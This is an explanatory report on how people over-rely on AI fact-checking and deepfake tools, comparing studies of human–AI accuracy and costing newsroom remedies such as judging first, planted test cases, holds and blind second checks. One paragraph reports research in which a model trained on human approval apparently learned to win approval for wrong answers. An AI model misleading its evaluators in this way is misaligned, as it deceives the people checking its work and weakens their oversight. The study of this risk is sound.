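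People who read ChatGPT's explanations were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT itself, which was right on 78% of the claims. Applying the DeepMind study's calculation to these figures gives a similar answer: passages help people more than explanations unless the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, and above about 73% the AI is more accurate alone. Each group had only 16 people and the model was GPT-3.5, so the agreement between the two studies is more informative than either set of percentages.

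People who caught ChatGPT's mistakes did so most often by noticing that an explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so wrong explanations may now be harder for readers to spot.

Showing the passages next to ChatGPT's explanation helped little. People took slightly longer than with the passages alone, yet when ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. The groups were small, so the gap is uncertain. Still, a vendor that lists sources below its tool's verdict shouldn't assume that they will keep users from accepting a wrong verdict.

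Tools that show evidence also depend on that evidence existing, and in breaking news there may be none yet. The search tool found everything needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest. A tool that gives verdicts can still produce a fluent answer when there is no reliable page to quote.

Training may make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that evaluators with three to ten minutes per answer approved more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human approval. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found major bugs in that training. When they corrected one of the experiments, the model became more accurate instead. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators,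 and they still consider the risk plausible.

### When people and AI do better together

Studies in other fields suggest the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

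| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but a person and an AI together were usually less accurate than whichever of them was better alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its tool makes checkers more accurate, even if the tool would be more accurate without them.

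One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

This explains why the routing rule worked in the DeepMind study. People were less accurate than the AI across all 1,918 sentences, but the rule gave them the 280 on which they were more accurate. Very few of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, much as an editor does with a detector's score.

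Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected this was because participants rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They checked the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

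When people got explanations from the AI but never learned the right answer, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both explanations and the right answer, the combination tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, with plausible values from −0.18 to 0.48). None of the studies randomly varied whether people learned the answer, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result.

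If feedback is the reason, newsrooms are at a disadvantage. A checker may not learn for days whether a clip was genuine, and by then they have handled hundreds of others and may not remember the detector's result. If the newsroom rejected the clip, the checker may never find out. A newsroom could send checkers the eventual answer along with their original decision and the detector's output.

### Practice and the loss of unaided skill

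The DeepMind raters improved with practice. In a later round, individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, seeing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference to accuracy. On the uncertain sentences, people who saw the full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, scored 70.0%, compared with 74.1% for people without help (p = 0.004). The same output had made no significant difference in the earlier round, when people without help outperformed the AI on these sentences by a smaller margin.

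The routing rule still worked with practised raters and no assistance, reaching 90.3%, close to the 91.3% from the earlier round with evidence. This supports the suspicion that practice accounted for part of that record. The improvement may not be all learning, though, since people who were bad at the task may have been less likely to return.

Professional checkers are probably more like the practised raters than the newcomers, so they may gain less from an AI assistant than most experiments suggest. A newsroom that tests a tool on trainees could buy one that makes its best checkers less accurate.

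Practice with an AI doesn't always build skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged four news pictures with headlines, half of them fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

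The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21 points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than they had been four weeks earlier, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.127). Most of the decline therefore appeared just after they had used the AI, and the evidence is too weak to show that they had forgotten how to spot fakes. They may have become less alert once the chatbot was gone, or tired of the task by the third visit. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group that did the same task without a chatbot.

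The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because Rani and colleagues had already removed the items it got wrong, so participants had little reason to keep checking it. Over the four weeks they agreed with it more often, and 18 of the 67 came to believe it was teaching them to recognise false information. Checkers' own sense of improvement is therefore a poor guide to whether they have improved, and a newsroom would have to test them without the tool to find out.

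People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fakes afterwards without help, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. Rani and colleagues looked at many features of the conversations, and this correlation was only just significant (p = 0.047), so it is a better reason to run an experiment than to buy such a chatbot.

The loss would matter most to a newsroom when the tool fails or a new generator defeats it, because its checkers would suddenly have to manage without the tool. The DeepMind raters, who mostly did the research themselves, got better over time, while the MIT participants, who had a chatbot to do it for them, did not. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that who did the research explains the difference.

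### Remedies and their cost in minutes

Several changes to how people work could reduce over-reliance on AI. The times below are rough estimates for written claims, based on the 2.5 minutes people took to read passages and the four minutes DeepMind's raters spent on a sentence. Checking video would usually take longer.

| Remedy | Extra staff time | Extra delay | Closest evidence | Time pressure in that evidence |
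|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Under a minute if the checker would have looked anyway | The same | Swaroop and colleagues | Yes, with logic puzzles |
| See evidence before a verdict | 1.5 minutes per claim | The same | Jain and colleagues, Si and colleagues | No |
| Planted test cases | 4 minutes per case | None | Berger and colleagues, indirectly | Not compared |
| Mandatory hold for high-impact items | Whatever work the hold allows | 10 minutes, for example | Bago and colleagues, indirectly | Only for the first answer |
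| Blind second check | 4 minutes | None if both people work at once | Jain and colleagues, indirectly | No |

**Judging first**, before seeing the AI's advice, has the best evidence under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people working against a timer followed fewer bad recommendations if they had answered before seeing the advice. Seeing the advice first saved more time when people were in a hurry, so a newsroom that hides the detector's result until its checkers have judged gives up some speed. People who have worked out their own answer may also pay too little attention to advice that is right.

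A newsroom need not make every fact-checker answer before seeing the AI's advice. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues divided people by how often they followed bad advice from the AI. Only those who seldom did so were more accurate with the AI than either people or the AI alone. The researchers suggest making the others answer first to slow them down.

If checkers record their judgement before seeing the AI's answer, a newsroom can also combine the two later. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because people and AI systems made different mistakes. If a checker sees the AI's answer first, the newsroom can't tell whether the checker agrees independently or was influenced by it.

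**Seeing evidence before a verdict** takes about a minute and a half longer per claim than reading an explanation. Neither study set a time limit, and the benefit depends on people reading what they are shown. A checker with 30 seconds might skim the quotations or look only for a phrase that confirms a first impression. Both studies either showed the verdict alongside the evidence or left it out. Neither tested showing the verdict only after the checker had read the evidence and answered, which would combine this remedy with having the checker judge first.

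**Planted test cases** are items with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI result, mixed into normal work. They show how often checkers follow the tool when it is wrong, which otherwise becomes clear only after someone discovers a mistake. They also give checkers immediate feedback, which breaking news doesn't.

Measuring how often checkers follow wrong AI results takes many cases. If a checker follows half of 20 planted wrong results, the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 72%, and those 20 cases would take the checker 80 minutes. Eight checkers with 20 cases each would give a team-wide rate accurate to within about eight percentage points. A newsroom could spread the cases over several months and use quiet periods, but it would then learn little about how people behave under pressure. It would also need a reliable way to keep planted wrong results from being published.

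Planted fakes might also make people more alert. In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, people caught fewer deepfakes when fakes were rarer. If one clip in 100 is fake and a newsroom adds four more fakes, a checker sees fakes about five times as often. That could also produce more false alarms, so the newsroom would have to plant genuine clips wrongly flagged as fake too.

**A mandatory hold** delays publication of certain items for a fixed time, whatever the tool's result. Like any wait, it is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it causes. In the headline experiment by Bago and colleagues, people who reconsidered without a time limit believed fewer false headlines, which suggests that a pause can help even without new evidence. But the puzzle-solvers kept their hurried habits after the timers were removed, so a ten-minute hold may achieve little if the checker spends it on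 the next clip. An editor could require each hold to produce a specific result, such as an answer from the person who filmed the clip or a decision to publish without one.

The hold has to apply to only a few items. Holding one of the 12 clips a desk publishes each day adds ten minutes of delay a day. If the desk holds all 12, staff will look for ways around the rule, probably most often by classifying important items as routine.

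In **a blind second check**, another person judges the item without seeing the first person's answer or the AI's. If two people are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 62.5% of items and be right on 90% of those. The other 37.5% need a third opinion or a hold.

Real checkers would gain less, because their mistakes overlap. In DeepMind's first round, combining five or six people's answers raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. With quoted evidence, combining answers on the uncertain sentences raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. But six people working four minutes each spend 24 minutes in total on one sentence. A newsroom could spend that much time on a claim that might start a panic, but on hardly any others.

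Two people can check a file at the same time without delaying publication, provided the second one is free. Finding that person is hard on a busy desk, because the events that most need a second opinion also occupy everyone. A newsroom could arrange in advance for someone on another desk or in another time zone to receive the original file and a neutral question, such as "Where and when was this filmed?", without the caption, the detector's score or a colleague's opinion.
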